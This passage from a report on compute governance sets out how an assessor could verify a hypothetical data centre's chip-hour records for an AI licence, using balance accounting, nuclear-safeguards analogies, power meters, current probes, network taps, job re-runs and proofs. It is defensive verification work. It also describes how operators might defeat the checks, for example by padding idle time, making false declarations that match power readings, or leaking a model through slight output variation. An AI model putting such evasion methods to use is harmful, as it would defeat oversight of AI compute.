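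Fennmark needs separate evidence of idle time. If it calculates idle time as whatever remains after the other entries, the balance will close every month even if some use went unrecorded. Telemetry can show that no program was running on a chip at each reading. Most of the error comes from missing readings and from work that starts and ends between readings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a processor that would also verify that a chip was idle or offline, but Fennmark can't buy one yet.

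Maintenance errors are usually small, and most involve wrong dates. If a technician returns an eight-chip server to service on the 10th but closes the repair ticket on the 14th, the balance will show 768 chip-hours as maintenance when the server could have been working.

Overhead covers health tests, software updates and clearing up between jobs. Fennmark might time 200 changeovers and multiply the average by the number in the month, which is why the error is so wide. Overhead excludes the time a job spends loading data or saving copies of a model, because the job's own hours already include it.

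The result is negative if the entries add up to more than capacity. This means Fennmark has counted some hours twice or left working chips off the register, and the assessor should investigate it as seriously as a positive gap.

### How the errors combine

Independent errors partly offset one another, because some figures will be too high and others too low. The usual way to combine them is to square each error, add the squares and take the square root. *Validation and demonstration of the AEFC as a practical safeguards tool* (2025), which tests a neutron counter for nuclear fuel, combines calibration and measurement errors this way when it estimates how much uranium-235 each fuel assembly still contains. For Fennmark, the calculation is:

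> √(7,200² + 57,600² + 32,500² + 9,000² + 50,000²) ≈ 83,700 chip-hours

Fennmark's estimated measurement error is equivalent to about 116 chips running for the month. The gap of 360,000 chip-hours is 4.3 times as large, so measurement error alone is unlikely to explain it. Either Fennmark has missed some use, or its error estimates are too low.

The combined error depends mostly on the largest individual errors. Halving the overhead error would reduce the combined error to about 71,600 chip-hours, while halving the maintenance error would reduce it only to about 83,300. Fennmark should therefore time overhead properly before it works on improving its repair tickets.

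Errors with a shared cause add up instead of partly canceling. Suppose the month's supported use consists of 100 equal jobs, each with a 5% error of 2,880 chip-hours. If the errors are independent, the error in the total is 28,800 chip-hours, equivalent to 40 chips running all month. If a scheduler fault overstates the length of every job by 5%, the error is 288,000 chip-hours, or 400 chips, and spreading the same use over more jobs won't reduce it. An applicant that treats all its errors as independent will greatly overstate the precision of its balance.

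Calibration can reduce a shared error. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) examines monitoring reactors by counting the antineutrinos (very light, uncharged particles) they emit. It found that detector bias was among the factors that most affected the test, and that the most effective correction was to calibrate the detector against data from an earlier fuel cycle. Fennmark's assessor could do something similar by running 100 chips for exactly 24 hours. If the log records 2,448 chip-hours instead of 2,400, it probably overstates other jobs by about 2% too, and tests on jobs of other sizes would show whether it does.

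### Nuclear material accounting

Plants that process uranium or plutonium keep a similar balance:

> Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the period with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 150. It should have 450 kilograms left, but staff measure 447. Whether the missing 3 kilograms are alarming depends on the measurement error. Even if no plutonium had been diverted, a difference of this size would occur often with a combined error of 2 kilograms, but almost never with an error of half a kilogram.

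An inspector has to choose how large a difference to tolerate. If errors are normally distributed, a limit of 1.645 standard deviations would wrongly flag a plant that has diverted nothing 5% of the time. A diversion exactly at the limit would go undetected half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. A diversion would have to be twice as large, or 3.29 standard deviations, for the inspector to have a 95% chance of catching it. At Fennmark, that is about 275,000 chip-hours, or 382 chips running all month. The calculation assumes that Fennmark's difference would average zero if nothing were diverted.

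The method becomes weaker as a facility grows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it with a 1% error, the standard deviation is 80 kilograms, or ten times the IAEA's figure. Likewise, a 1% error at a data centre with 1,000 chips is 10 chips, but at one with 100,000 it is 1,000 chips, which is more than the US access threshold.

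A compute balance is harder to check afterwards than a plutonium balance. Unused plutonium stays in the vault, and an inspector who doubts the records can measure it again. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA commonly responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a site's physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. Fennmark's assessor can recount the chips, but cannot determine how long they sat idle unless telemetry recorded it at the time.

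Compute also leaves no physical stock that an assessor can measure. A trained model remains after a run, but an assessor cannot tell from its size how many chip-hours went into it. Developers can repeat operations, or abandon a run and start again, so two developers can use very different amounts of compute and end up with similar models. An assessor can rerun part of a job to check a claim about it, which is more like repeating an experiment than taking inventory.

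Reactor monitoring is a better comparison, because the inspector can't weigh the fuel in a running reactor either. For fuel that mixes uranium and plutonium, *Nuclear Reactor Safeguarding with Neutrino Detection for MOX Loading Verification* (2023) proposes that an inspector predict the neutrino count from the fuel the operator declares, measure the actual count, and calculate how likely the difference would be if the declaration were true. But the prediction may depend on other things the operator reports. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* warns that an operator could undermine its test by misreporting the reactor's power.

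Compute is easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect. An assessor who has counted the chips has an upper limit on use before reading any logs, whereas a nuclear plant has to measure all the material that comes in.

### Why balance chips and not something else

The balance could in principle start from a resource other than compute. Baker and colleagues compare compute with five alternatives by how specific each is to large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is. High-end chips do relatively well on both counts. Algorithms are also relatively specialised, but they have almost no physical footprint. Datasets are just as easy to hide, and smaller AI projects use them too. Skilled staff are more visible, but they don't spend all their time on AI.

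Electricity has a large footprint, but it has many uses besides computing and can be hard to trace from a power plant to everything that consumes it. Water is the least reliable measure because evaporative cooling uses roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres an hour for each megawatt, while data centres that use chillers may need none. Chips are therefore the best basis for the balance, and electricity seems more useful as a check on it.

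### When the records are in FLOP

The balance depends on measured chip-hours, and converting from FLOP can introduce an error larger than the violation it is supposed to reveal. Suppose Fennmark devotes another month to its training run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its staff book the run from the FLOP figure, assuming 40% utilisation, but the chips actually achieved 45%:

| Entry | Booked chip-hours | Actual chip-hours |
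|---|---|---|
| Training run | 6,741,000 | 5,992,000 |
| Idle time | 215,000 | 215,000 |
| Maintenance | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Overhead | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Unaccounted compute | 0 | 749,000 |

The accounts balance exactly, but about 750,000 chip-hours are unexplained. That is equivalent to about 1,040 chips running all month, well above the 758 H100s that take a restricted customer past 12 million TPP. This can happen without anyone lying, since 40% is a reasonable guess.

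The same weakness affects the reverse conversion, from billed hours to FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald would let a cloud provider that can't measure utilisation estimate a customer's FLOP from billed hours and a default utilisation figure. They would also have the provider check its total against all billed hours, which would catch a missing job but not a wrong default.

An assessor who doesn't trust the developer's logs needs another way to measure the total. Baker and colleagues outline three methods that use sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, and each must account for utilisation. The researchers assume that the assessor has separately verified how many operations the declared jobs required.

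One method counts the hours during which chips were active, then credits the developer with the hours its declared work would have taken on efficient hardware:

> Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The assessor assumes a high utilisation so that the developer can't hide capacity by running more efficiently than expected. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach about 50%. At that rate, the assessor would credit Fennmark's run with 5.39 million chip-hours. If Fennmark ran at 40% and used 6.74 million, it couldn't explain 1.35 million chip-hours, equal to 1,870 chips running for the month. To avoid such false alarms, the assessor could assume the best rate achievable in practice and help the developer reach it. That seems practical between governments but odd in a licence application, because the assessor would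 then be auditing results it had helped produce.

Another method estimates the number of operations the hardware performed by multiplying power use by energy efficiency and summing over time. But efficiency depends on the type of work, the temperature and the age of the chips, among other things. The time of day can also matter. Meta found that throughput varied by 1 to 2% over the day while it was training Llama 3.

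The same power reading may also be consistent with different amounts of work. Suppose that, at a given power level, one server could perform 100 operations of type A or 200 of type B, while a second could perform 200 of type A or 100 of type B. A dishonest operator could declare 100 operations on each server but run 200 on each, hiding half the work. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only declarations that assign work to servers in a roughly efficient way, which would rule out this false declaration.

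This second method also has to allow for repeated operations. If Fennmark recomputed the whole forward pass, an assessor who didn't allow for it would find a quarter of the work unexplained. Banning repetition would remove the problem but make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference doesn't normally repeat operations.

The last method compares physical signatures. The assessor records how a job's power draw or data traffic rises and falls, and credits only the chip-hours that match the pattern expected from the declared work. To find the expected pattern, the assessor could run the job on similar hardware or have the developer model it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and call for research on whether this is possible.

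None of the three is ready for use in deciding a licence application. For now, Fennmark should record the hours its scheduler and telemetry measured and use FLOP estimates only to find jobs that look too long.

### How large a gap matters

The tolerable gap between recorded use and total capacity should depend on the licence condition rather than be set at a round percentage. A gap is material if it could hide enough compute to change the authority's finding on whether the developer met that condition.

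If restricted companies are limited to 757 H100s, whether a gap between recorded use and total capacity is material depends on how many chips they already have. If Heron has 400 chips and is the only restricted customer, another 358 would break the limit. Over a month, 358 chips provide about 258,000 chip-hours, or 3.6% of Fennmark's capacity, so a 5% gap is material because it could hide that many chips. If restricted companies had 700 chips, another 58 would break the limit, and those would be only 0.6% of capacity.

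The assessor also has to allow for error in the gap itself, which gives a simple test, measured in chips:

> Recorded restricted use + unaccounted compute + allowance for error ≤ 757

An allowance of 1.645 standard deviations is about 191 chips at Fennmark. With Heron at 400 chips, Fennmark passes only if its measured gap is at most 166 chips, or about 1.7% of capacity. An authority could also use the formula to decide how much restricted business to permit. If Fennmark's gap is usually 100 chips, restricted companies could have 466 chips before Fennmark fails. Fennmark has a commercial reason to improve its records, because it could then sell more of its capacity to these companies.

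The test assumes that restricted companies used every unexplained chip-hour. This will usually be untrue, so a failed test should start an inquiry rather than count as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then investigating the site or activity more closely if necessary. They also suggest that partial penalties for ambiguous findings could deter a party from building a large violation out of several small ones.

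A limit on the size of a training run needs a different figure. At 40% utilisation, 360,000 chip-hours provide about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5% of 10^25. A developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it the following month, so the same gap every month would provide enough compute to pass 10^25 FLOP in about 20 months. The authority should therefore limit the cumulative gap as well as the monthly one.

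Gaps at different sites can add up in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several clusters of about 5,000 chips might be used together for a large training run. If Fennmark had four such sites, each with a 5% gap, it would have 1,000 unexplained chips in total.

### How often to close the balance

A monthly balance gives only an average. Fennmark's gap of 360,000 chip-hours could mean 500 chips for the whole month, 5,000 chips for three days, or all 10,000 for a day and a half. An average below 757 chips therefore doesn't show that use stayed below 757 throughout the month.

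The reverse problem, in which the monthly balance misses a restricted customer's use, is worse. If such a customer uses 758 chips for one day, it consumes 18,192 chip-hours. That is just 0.25% of the month's capacity and less than a quarter of the balance's standard deviation, so the balance would almost certainly not reveal it. Yet at 40% utilisation, those chip-hours are enough to fine-tune a 200-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens.

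Closing the balance every day makes the same violation much easier to see, because 758 chips are 7.6% of one day's capacity. How much easier depends on how the errors vary from day to day. If the error is the same every day, Fennmark's monthly figure of 83,700 chip-hours becomes 2,790 a day, and the violation is 6.5 times as large. If errors vary independently, the daily figure is about 15,300, because errors have less chance to offset one another in a day than over a month. The violation is then only 1.2 times as large as the daily figure.

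The authority can work backwards from this to decide how accurate the records must be:

> Largest acceptable error = chips over the limit × shortest time that matters ÷ safety factor

For 758 chips, one day and a safety factor of 3.29, the daily error must be no more than about 5,500 chip-hours, or 2.3% of a day's capacity. That factor gives a 95% chance of detection but a 5% chance of a false alarm on each day of honest reporting, or about 18 false alarms a year. Raising the alarm limit to three standard deviations would reduce false alarms to about one every two years. To keep the same chance of detection, Fennmark would then have to bring the daily error below about 1.6% of capacity.

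The shortest violation that the balance must detect is a policy choice, which section 744.24 appears to leave open. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and how to aggregate access. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Hourly balances would catch shorter violations, but a two-minute clock error is 3% of an hour. For periods shorter than an hour, account limits and scheduler settings are better evidence.

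Longer periods are still useful for finding small, persistent gaps. If Fennmark fails to explain 1% of its capacity each month, the monthly gap of 72,000 chip-hours is within the monthly error. Over a year the gap adds up to 864,000 chip-hours, about three times the annual error if the monthly errors are independent. If the same error recurs every month, the annual total is no more conclusive than the monthly one, and only calibration would help.

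Fennmark could sensibly run an automatic balance every day, close its books each month when invoices and repair records are available, and keep a running total for the year. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report customers' FLOP twice a year, which may be enough for a limit on cumulative use. Reports twice a year are much too infrequent to detect a breach of an access limit, because one day's use of 758 chips is only about 0.04% of Fennmark's six-month capacity.

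### False entries that balance

Even a very small gap doesn't prove that the declared uses were truthful. If an administrator runs 200,000 chip-hours of Heron's work under an internal project code, the record names the wrong customer, but total supported use is still correct and the gap doesn't change. The gap also stays the same if Fennmark describes a training job as inference, or if Larkfield secretly trains a model for a restricted company on chips it did rent.

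Baker and colleagues draw on the IAEA's distinction between "correct" declarations, which describe the declared activities accurately, and "complete" ones, which leave nothing out. The compute balance tests completeness, but only at sites the assessor knows about. To test correctness, the assessor has to check individual entries against evidence that the person who wrote them could not have altered.

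A dishonest applicant that understands the balance will try to hide the gap, most easily by overstating idle time and overhead. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a gap that is always close to zero. If Fennmark is recording honestly and its error is 83,700 chip-hours, its monthly gap should vary by roughly that amount. Twelve months in a row within 5,000 chip-hours of zero would suggest that somebody was adjusting the entries to fit, or that the errors were much smaller than Fennmark had claimed.

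## Testing the records against independent evidence

An assessor who suspects that somebody has adjusted the entries needs evidence that Fennmark's staff did not produce. It could come from a power meter, a device on the network cables, a second run of the same job, or the chips themselves. These sources can show whether a chip was busy, what kind of work it did, and whether a job was the one in the log. None of them would identify a customer's ultimate parent, so the assessor would still need ownership documents.

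### Power meters

The crudest measurement comes from the electricity grid. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a utility can see a continuous load of 10 megawatts, roughly what a site like Fennmark's would draw, but cannot tell from the load's size that it is used for AI. The paper also notes that the method needs the utility's cooperation, which an applicant could authorise.

Meters that the assessor owns and seals, on the supply to each rack, are more useful. Because the energy per operation varies, though, the same reading can fit different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much hidden computation a reading leaves possible:

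> Hidden work ≤ declared work × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation + allowance for overhead

Suppose Fennmark declares work that fills half of a server's capacity. If each declared operation could take between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and each hidden operation takes at least 0.5, then hidden work could use up to 40% of capacity and still be consistent with the energy reading, before any allowance for overhead. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, so the maximum is whichever is smaller, the energy limit or the time limit.

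On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power reading could fail to rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. An uncooperative operator could actually hide at least 41%. With the tightest extra restrictions, including re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. If that carried over to Fennmark, it would equal 590 chips. Heron already has 400, so even this best result could not show that restricted companies stayed below 758. The 5.9% limit also holds only if the meter is perfect and the declared work really ran.

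Power is a better test of idle time. When a server has no declared work, the first part of the formula is zero, and only uncertainty about overhead can conceal a job. An idle chip draws a small fraction of the power of a busy one. An assessor could measure some servers known to be idle, then compare rack readings with Fennmark's 650,000 idle chip-hours.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, looks for the regular rhythm of a large training run in the power draw of a whole data centre. The researchers generated all their power traces from a mathematical model, so the results give no error rate for a real site.

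### Current probes on individual chips

A probe on one chip's supply cable picks up much faster changes than a rack meter does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip's current changes when it updates the model's parameters, a step that inference lacks.

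In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that needs no examples of training workloads. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 over 62 runs, then fitted a model only to permitted work (reading prompts, generating answers and idling). The model scored each five-second window by how little it resembled that work. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate set of permitted recordings. For continuous monitoring, an alarm began when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

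| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows of prohibited training flagged | At least 99.9% |
| Episodes of training time-shared with permitted work | 188 of 188 detected |
| Median delay before a new alarm | 3.0 seconds |
| Alarms during declared work | 1 in 8.8 hours |
| Permitted windows wrongly flagged | 0.6% when generating answers, 0.1% when idle |

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came during that time. The chip ran permitted inference for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms in that period, but the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. The test day also included no prompt reading. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day across Fennmark's 10,000 chips, so an assessor would have to monitor a sample of chips, or investigate only when several chips on one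 job raised alarms together.

The detection figures also have limits. Kimpson measured the 99.9% on development recordings, while the 188 episodes came from a separate test day. The monitor raised a new alarm in 141 of those episodes. In the other 47, an alarm was already active when training began. All the AI work used one 168-million-parameter model. Fennmark's 200-billion-parameter model is about 1,200 times larger and would run across many servers, a setup the experiment did not test.

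The method also depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of later idle time, which is an obvious error. If the recordings include training, however, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work known to be training. Recording over several days also matters, because with a reference from one session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

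An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor's alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Such a monitor would suit a licence that allowed Heron to run only one product-search model on named servers, since any other work would break the condition. On servers that Fennmark rents to dozens of customers, every new program could set off an alarm. The probe also could not distinguish Heron's requests from another customer's requests to the same model.

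Operators may try to disguise their work. In the hardest case Gargiulo and Kulp tested, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but an additional rule raised it to at least 98%.

### Fingerprinting network traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every link between a cluster and the outside world. The process has four steps:

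1. A device at each tap calculates a hash of every group of data packets.
2. The device sends the assessor only the hashes. An optical splitter gives Fennmark a copy, so that Fennmark can confirm nothing else was sent.
3. Fennmark keeps the original data.
4. The assessor later picks some hashes, and Fennmark sends the matching data to a secure facility that re-runs the jobs and compares the results.

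Fennmark has to commit to a version of events before it knows which parts the assessor will check. The device also standardises packet timing and certain header fields so that neither side can use them to pass hidden messages.

The assessor might still guess very short messages from their hashes. A language model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so anyone could hash every possible one-token message and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

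Storage appears affordable. The researchers estimate that an operator with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, which they put below 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Fennmark, with a tenth of the chips, would pay about €2.25 million. These estimates are deliberately high, and more efficient packaging could reduce them by orders of magnitude.

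The other performance figures are also estimates, because the researchers have not built the device, and they report no detection rates. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. They point out that stock exchanges and military networks already use fast taps, which makes the hardware plausible but doesn't test the whole design.

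Taps at the edge of a cluster also cannot directly show what happened inside it. A hidden job that sends out very little data may escape notice, so the assessor would still need a compute balance. The largest remaining leak is through small variations in a model's answers that a re-run cannot reproduce exactly. The researchers estimate that in the worst case these variations could carry 40 megabits a second out of a 200,000-chip cluster, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days.

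### Combining taps, commitments and re-runs

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a fuller design that combines taps with random re-running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, hosts the working draft. For inference, the taps would surround groups of a few hundred chips instead of a whole data centre. The operator would also keep a manifest linking each series of hashes to its job.

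When the assessor picks a hash, the operator supplies the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre. At least three computers there repeat the job, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They release a verdict only if they all agree, and the verifier never sees the customer's data.

Suppose the assessor picks a hash listed in Fennmark's manifest for Heron's February fine-tuning job. If Fennmark cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, someone has to investigate whether the recorded settings were wrong, the equipment failed, or the job was not what Fennmark claimed. If the three computers' results differ from one another, they release nothing, and the investigation starts with the computers.

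Heron's 256-chip job might fit inside one monitored group, but a training run on all 10,000 chips would not. Cankaya says monitoring training requires either a much larger perimeter or taps on the very fast connections between chips, and it is not yet clear that such taps would be practical.

The design is for rival governments that each assume the other's chips are compromised. An ordinary licence application needs less, because Fennmark and its assessor could probably agree on one computer that both trust. The useful part for licensing is the sequence in which the operator commits to its records, the assessor picks some at random, and the computer re-runs the jobs they describe. The daily hashes of Fennmark's job log would commit it to its records without any taps.

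Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built it, and Cankaya asks security specialists for help with the draft's account of possible attacks.

### Re-running part of a job

An assessor can re-run a job without special equipment if Fennmark has saved the model at intervals, along with the data and software. Re-running ten minutes of Heron's fine-tuning job would take about 43 chip-hours, worth $107 at Fennmark's price. A matching result would confirm that the logged job produces the saved model. The assessor can also compare the time taken. If steps logged as taking ten minutes finish in three on the same chips, the job probably took less time than logged, and the other seven minutes may have gone to something else.

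Large training runs take more compute to check. If Fennmark saved a copy every hour during its 28-day run on 10,000 chips, there would be about 674 segments. Re-running ten of them would take 100,000 chip-hours, or 1.5% of the original run. Few assessors have 10,000 chips, so they would probably have to re-run the segments on Fennmark's chips and watch the process closely.

#### Why the numbers can differ

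Re-running a computation can give slightly different numbers even if the developer is honest, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can therefore change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the two 0.4s are added first, they make 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes at once.

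Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. Repeated inference runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when these conditions stayed the same:

- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the number format the operator used
- the way the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
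- the number of requests in each batch

Only the batch size normally changes while a model is running, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Changing the software can have a large effect. Moving between two older versions of Nvidia's software changed some of a model's internal values by 1–5%.

The assessor doesn't need the same chips if it can imitate their rounding. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced all 71 million values in one test of a small language model. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 text sequences a day from a much larger model would take three server processors in theory and at least ten times as many in practice.

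Some software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so even an identical setup can give different results. This was rare in the inference tests, but it is more common in training, which the experiments did not cover. Developers can avoid it with deterministic software, and a licence could require such software for jobs the assessor may want to re-run.

#### How to set a tolerance

Where exact matching is impossible, the assessor has to decide how large a difference to accept. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) addresses this problem for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Changing the batch size altered values by up to about 0.0000001 in a 32-bit format and 0.0001 in a 16-bit format. Values in one compressed 8-bit format varied by up to 0.03. For compressed embeddings, the researchers looked for the smallest tested tolerance that accepted every honest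 result.

Those figures would not suit a training run, but an assessor could use the same method. Before the trial period, Fennmark might run 200 jobs under observation, covering every chip model, software version and batch size it intends to use. The assessor would set the tolerance at the largest difference it found. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The assessor would then run some jobs with the wrong model or data. If any of their results fell within the tolerance, the test would be too loose to catch that kind of false entry.

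Differences can grow during training because each step starts from the result of the last one, so a tolerance set for ten minutes of training should not be applied to ten hours. Comparing short segments between saved copies of the model limits this growth.

### Signed reports from the chip

The signed checks in Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service are a form of attestation, in which a chip signs reports about itself. The assessor sends a random number, and the chip signs a reply that includes it, so nobody can pass off an old reply as new. Attestation needs software but no extra sensors. The service's signed checks don't work on Fennmark's H100s, however.

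A signed identity does not show what work the chip did. For that, the chip would have to measure its own activity in a way the operator could not alter, and then sign the result. Kimpson and colleagues say this would require tamper-resistant measurements and signed monitoring software that do not yet exist. Ordinary chip telemetry passes through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones. Genuine readings can be very informative. Kimpson cites a study in which Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry to identify training with 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU.

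Cankaya's draft avoids relying on any chip that both sides must trust, partly because a manufacturer could hide a flaw that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A hidden flaw is less of a worry for a US licence, because BIS may be willing to trust Nvidia's keys and Fennmark has little chance to interfere with Nvidia's factories. Tampering after delivery is a more realistic risk. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in its customers passing the check, so an assessor should not rely on Nvidia's service alone.

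### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let Fennmark show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the customer's data or the model's weights. Fennmark would first publish a hash of the weights. Its software would then produce a proof that those weights turned a particular input into a particular output, and the assessor's software would check the proof. The assessor would need no equipment at the site. If the proof method is sound, a false proof is extremely unlikely to pass.

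The main obstacle is the computing time each proof takes. Cankaya reports that one system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. One chip could produce about 108 such proofs a day, which may be enough to spot-check inference.

Proving a whole training run is far from feasible at that speed. Fennmark's 8 trillion training tokens would need about 3.9 billion passes of this length. Even for the 13-billion-parameter model, the proofs would take roughly 870 million chip-hours, about 130 times as many as Fennmark's actual run used. That estimate covers only the forward passes, and Fennmark's model is 15 times larger.

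These systems also calculate with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of normal AI chips. A proof that included the chip's exact rounding would take even more computation. Even if Fennmark proved every job in its log, it could still have left a job out of the log.

### What is ready to use

No method in the lower half of this table is supported by evidence from a working data centre. An assessor could try one alongside the established checks, but should not grant or refuse a certificate based on its result.

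| Method | What to install | What it can establish | Known error | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack power meters | Sealed meters on the supply | Whether a server listed as idle was busy | Needs calibration at each site; poor at measuring amounts of work | **Usable now** |
| Signed chip identity | Software, on supported chips | That a chip is genuine and its configuration unaltered | Forgery unlikely unless someone extracts the key | **Usable now** |
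| Hashes of the job log | Software and an outside recipient | That nobody changed the log later | Misses entries that were false or absent from the start | **Usable now** |
| Re-running sampled inference | Saved inputs, weights and settings | That a declared job gave the declared result | Exact match in tests with most software | **Usable now**, with good records |
| Re-running training segments | Saved copies of the model; many chips | That a segment is genuine, and how long it takes | Depends on a tolerance set for each site | **Trial use** |
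| Current probes | A probe on each monitored chip | That a chip did undeclared work | One alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, mostly idle | **Experimental** |
| Training detection from site power | A meter on the site's supply | That a large training run took place | Simulated data only | **Experimental** |
| Network fingerprinting | Taps on every outside link; storage | That declared jobs explain the traffic | Not measured | **Design only** |
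| Signed reports of work done | New chip hardware or firmware | How much work a chip did | Not measured | **Not yet available** |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Proving software and extra chips | That one calculation was correct | False proofs very unlikely; misses undeclared jobs | **Experimental** |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The same, on a far larger scale | That a training run was genuine | Not measured at this scale | **Impractical for large models** |

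## Choosing the standard to certify against

An assessor can get evidence from power readings and re-run jobs, but someone still has to decide how much is enough for a certificate. Other fields have standards for judging whether outsiders can rely on a company's records. These standards weren't designed for compute, so the choice depends on how well each would test the three abilities that Fennmark's system needs: identifying chips and users, separating permitted from restricted uses, and tracking amounts over time.

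### The accounting survey before a US government contract

A US agency that agrees to reimburse a seller's costs, rather than pay a fixed price, depends on the seller's own books, much as a licensing authority would depend on Fennmark's logs. The government therefore examines the seller's accounting system before awarding a first contract of this kind. *Accounting System Requirements and Pre-Award Audits*, from the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), describes the process. The contracting office or the Defense Contract Management Agency surveys the company and asks DCAA to evaluate the design of the system. The contracting side makes the decision after DCAA reports back.

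The survey uses Standard Form 1408, a checklist from the General Services Administration (GSA). The form, *Preaward Survey of Prospective Contractor (Accounting System)* (2014), lists ten features the accounting system should have. Several depend on the difference between direct costs, which belong to one contract (such as an engineer's wages), and indirect costs, which several contracts share (such as rent). The right-hand column below is a suggested translation into compute terms, which no government has adopted.

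| SF 1408 criterion | Suggested compute criterion |
|---|---|
| Segregate direct from indirect costs | Separate chip-hours that serve one customer or project from shared overhead, such as health tests |
| Identify and accumulate direct costs by contract | Assign every job to a customer and project, and total the chip-hours for each |
| Allocate indirect costs by a logical and consistent method | Divide shared servers between customers by a written method that stays the same all period |
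| Accumulate costs under general ledger control | Post all use to one central record, and compare its total with the chips' capacity |
| Keep time records that identify labour by cost objective | Log which chips worked on which job, and when |
| Charge labour to the appropriate cost objectives | Charge those hours to the right customer, including failed attempts |
| Determine the costs of each contract at least monthly | Total each customer's use at least monthly, and more often if the licence limits access |
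| Exclude costs that the contract does not allow | Keep restricted or unapproved jobs out of the total for permitted use, and report them separately |
| Identify costs by line item and unit, if the contract requires it | Total compute by model or by chip type, if the licence requires it |
| Segregate preproduction from production costs | Separate experiments from main training runs, and both from inference |

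The form also covers the figures a contractor needs under a "limitation of cost" clause. That clause requires the contractor to warn the government when it expects its costs to pass 75% of the estimate within the next 60 days. A similar rule could require Fennmark to warn the authority before restricted customers' access passes 568 H100s, about three-quarters of the 757 that fit under the US threshold.

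The comparison is weaker on which errors an auditor most needs to catch. A contractor gains by charging the government for work it did for somebody else, so an auditor has good reason to start from the ledger and look for the timesheet or invoice behind each entry. Fennmark would gain by leaving restricted work out of its log, so its assessor also has to start from the chips and the telemetry and look for the matching log entries. None of the ten criteria clearly requires this, so the suggested ledger criterion adds a comparison with capacity.

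The survey is also mainly a check of design. *DFARS Business Systems Tips for Government Contractors* (2024), by the accounting firm Forvis, contrasts it with audits after award, which test both design and operation. DCAA's audit manual, *CAM Chapter 05* (2025), covers the survey and those audits in separate sections. The survey form does include a question on whether the system is in full operation. If it isn't, the auditor describes which parts are running, set up but not yet running, anticipated or nonexistent, and can recommend an award with a follow-on review.

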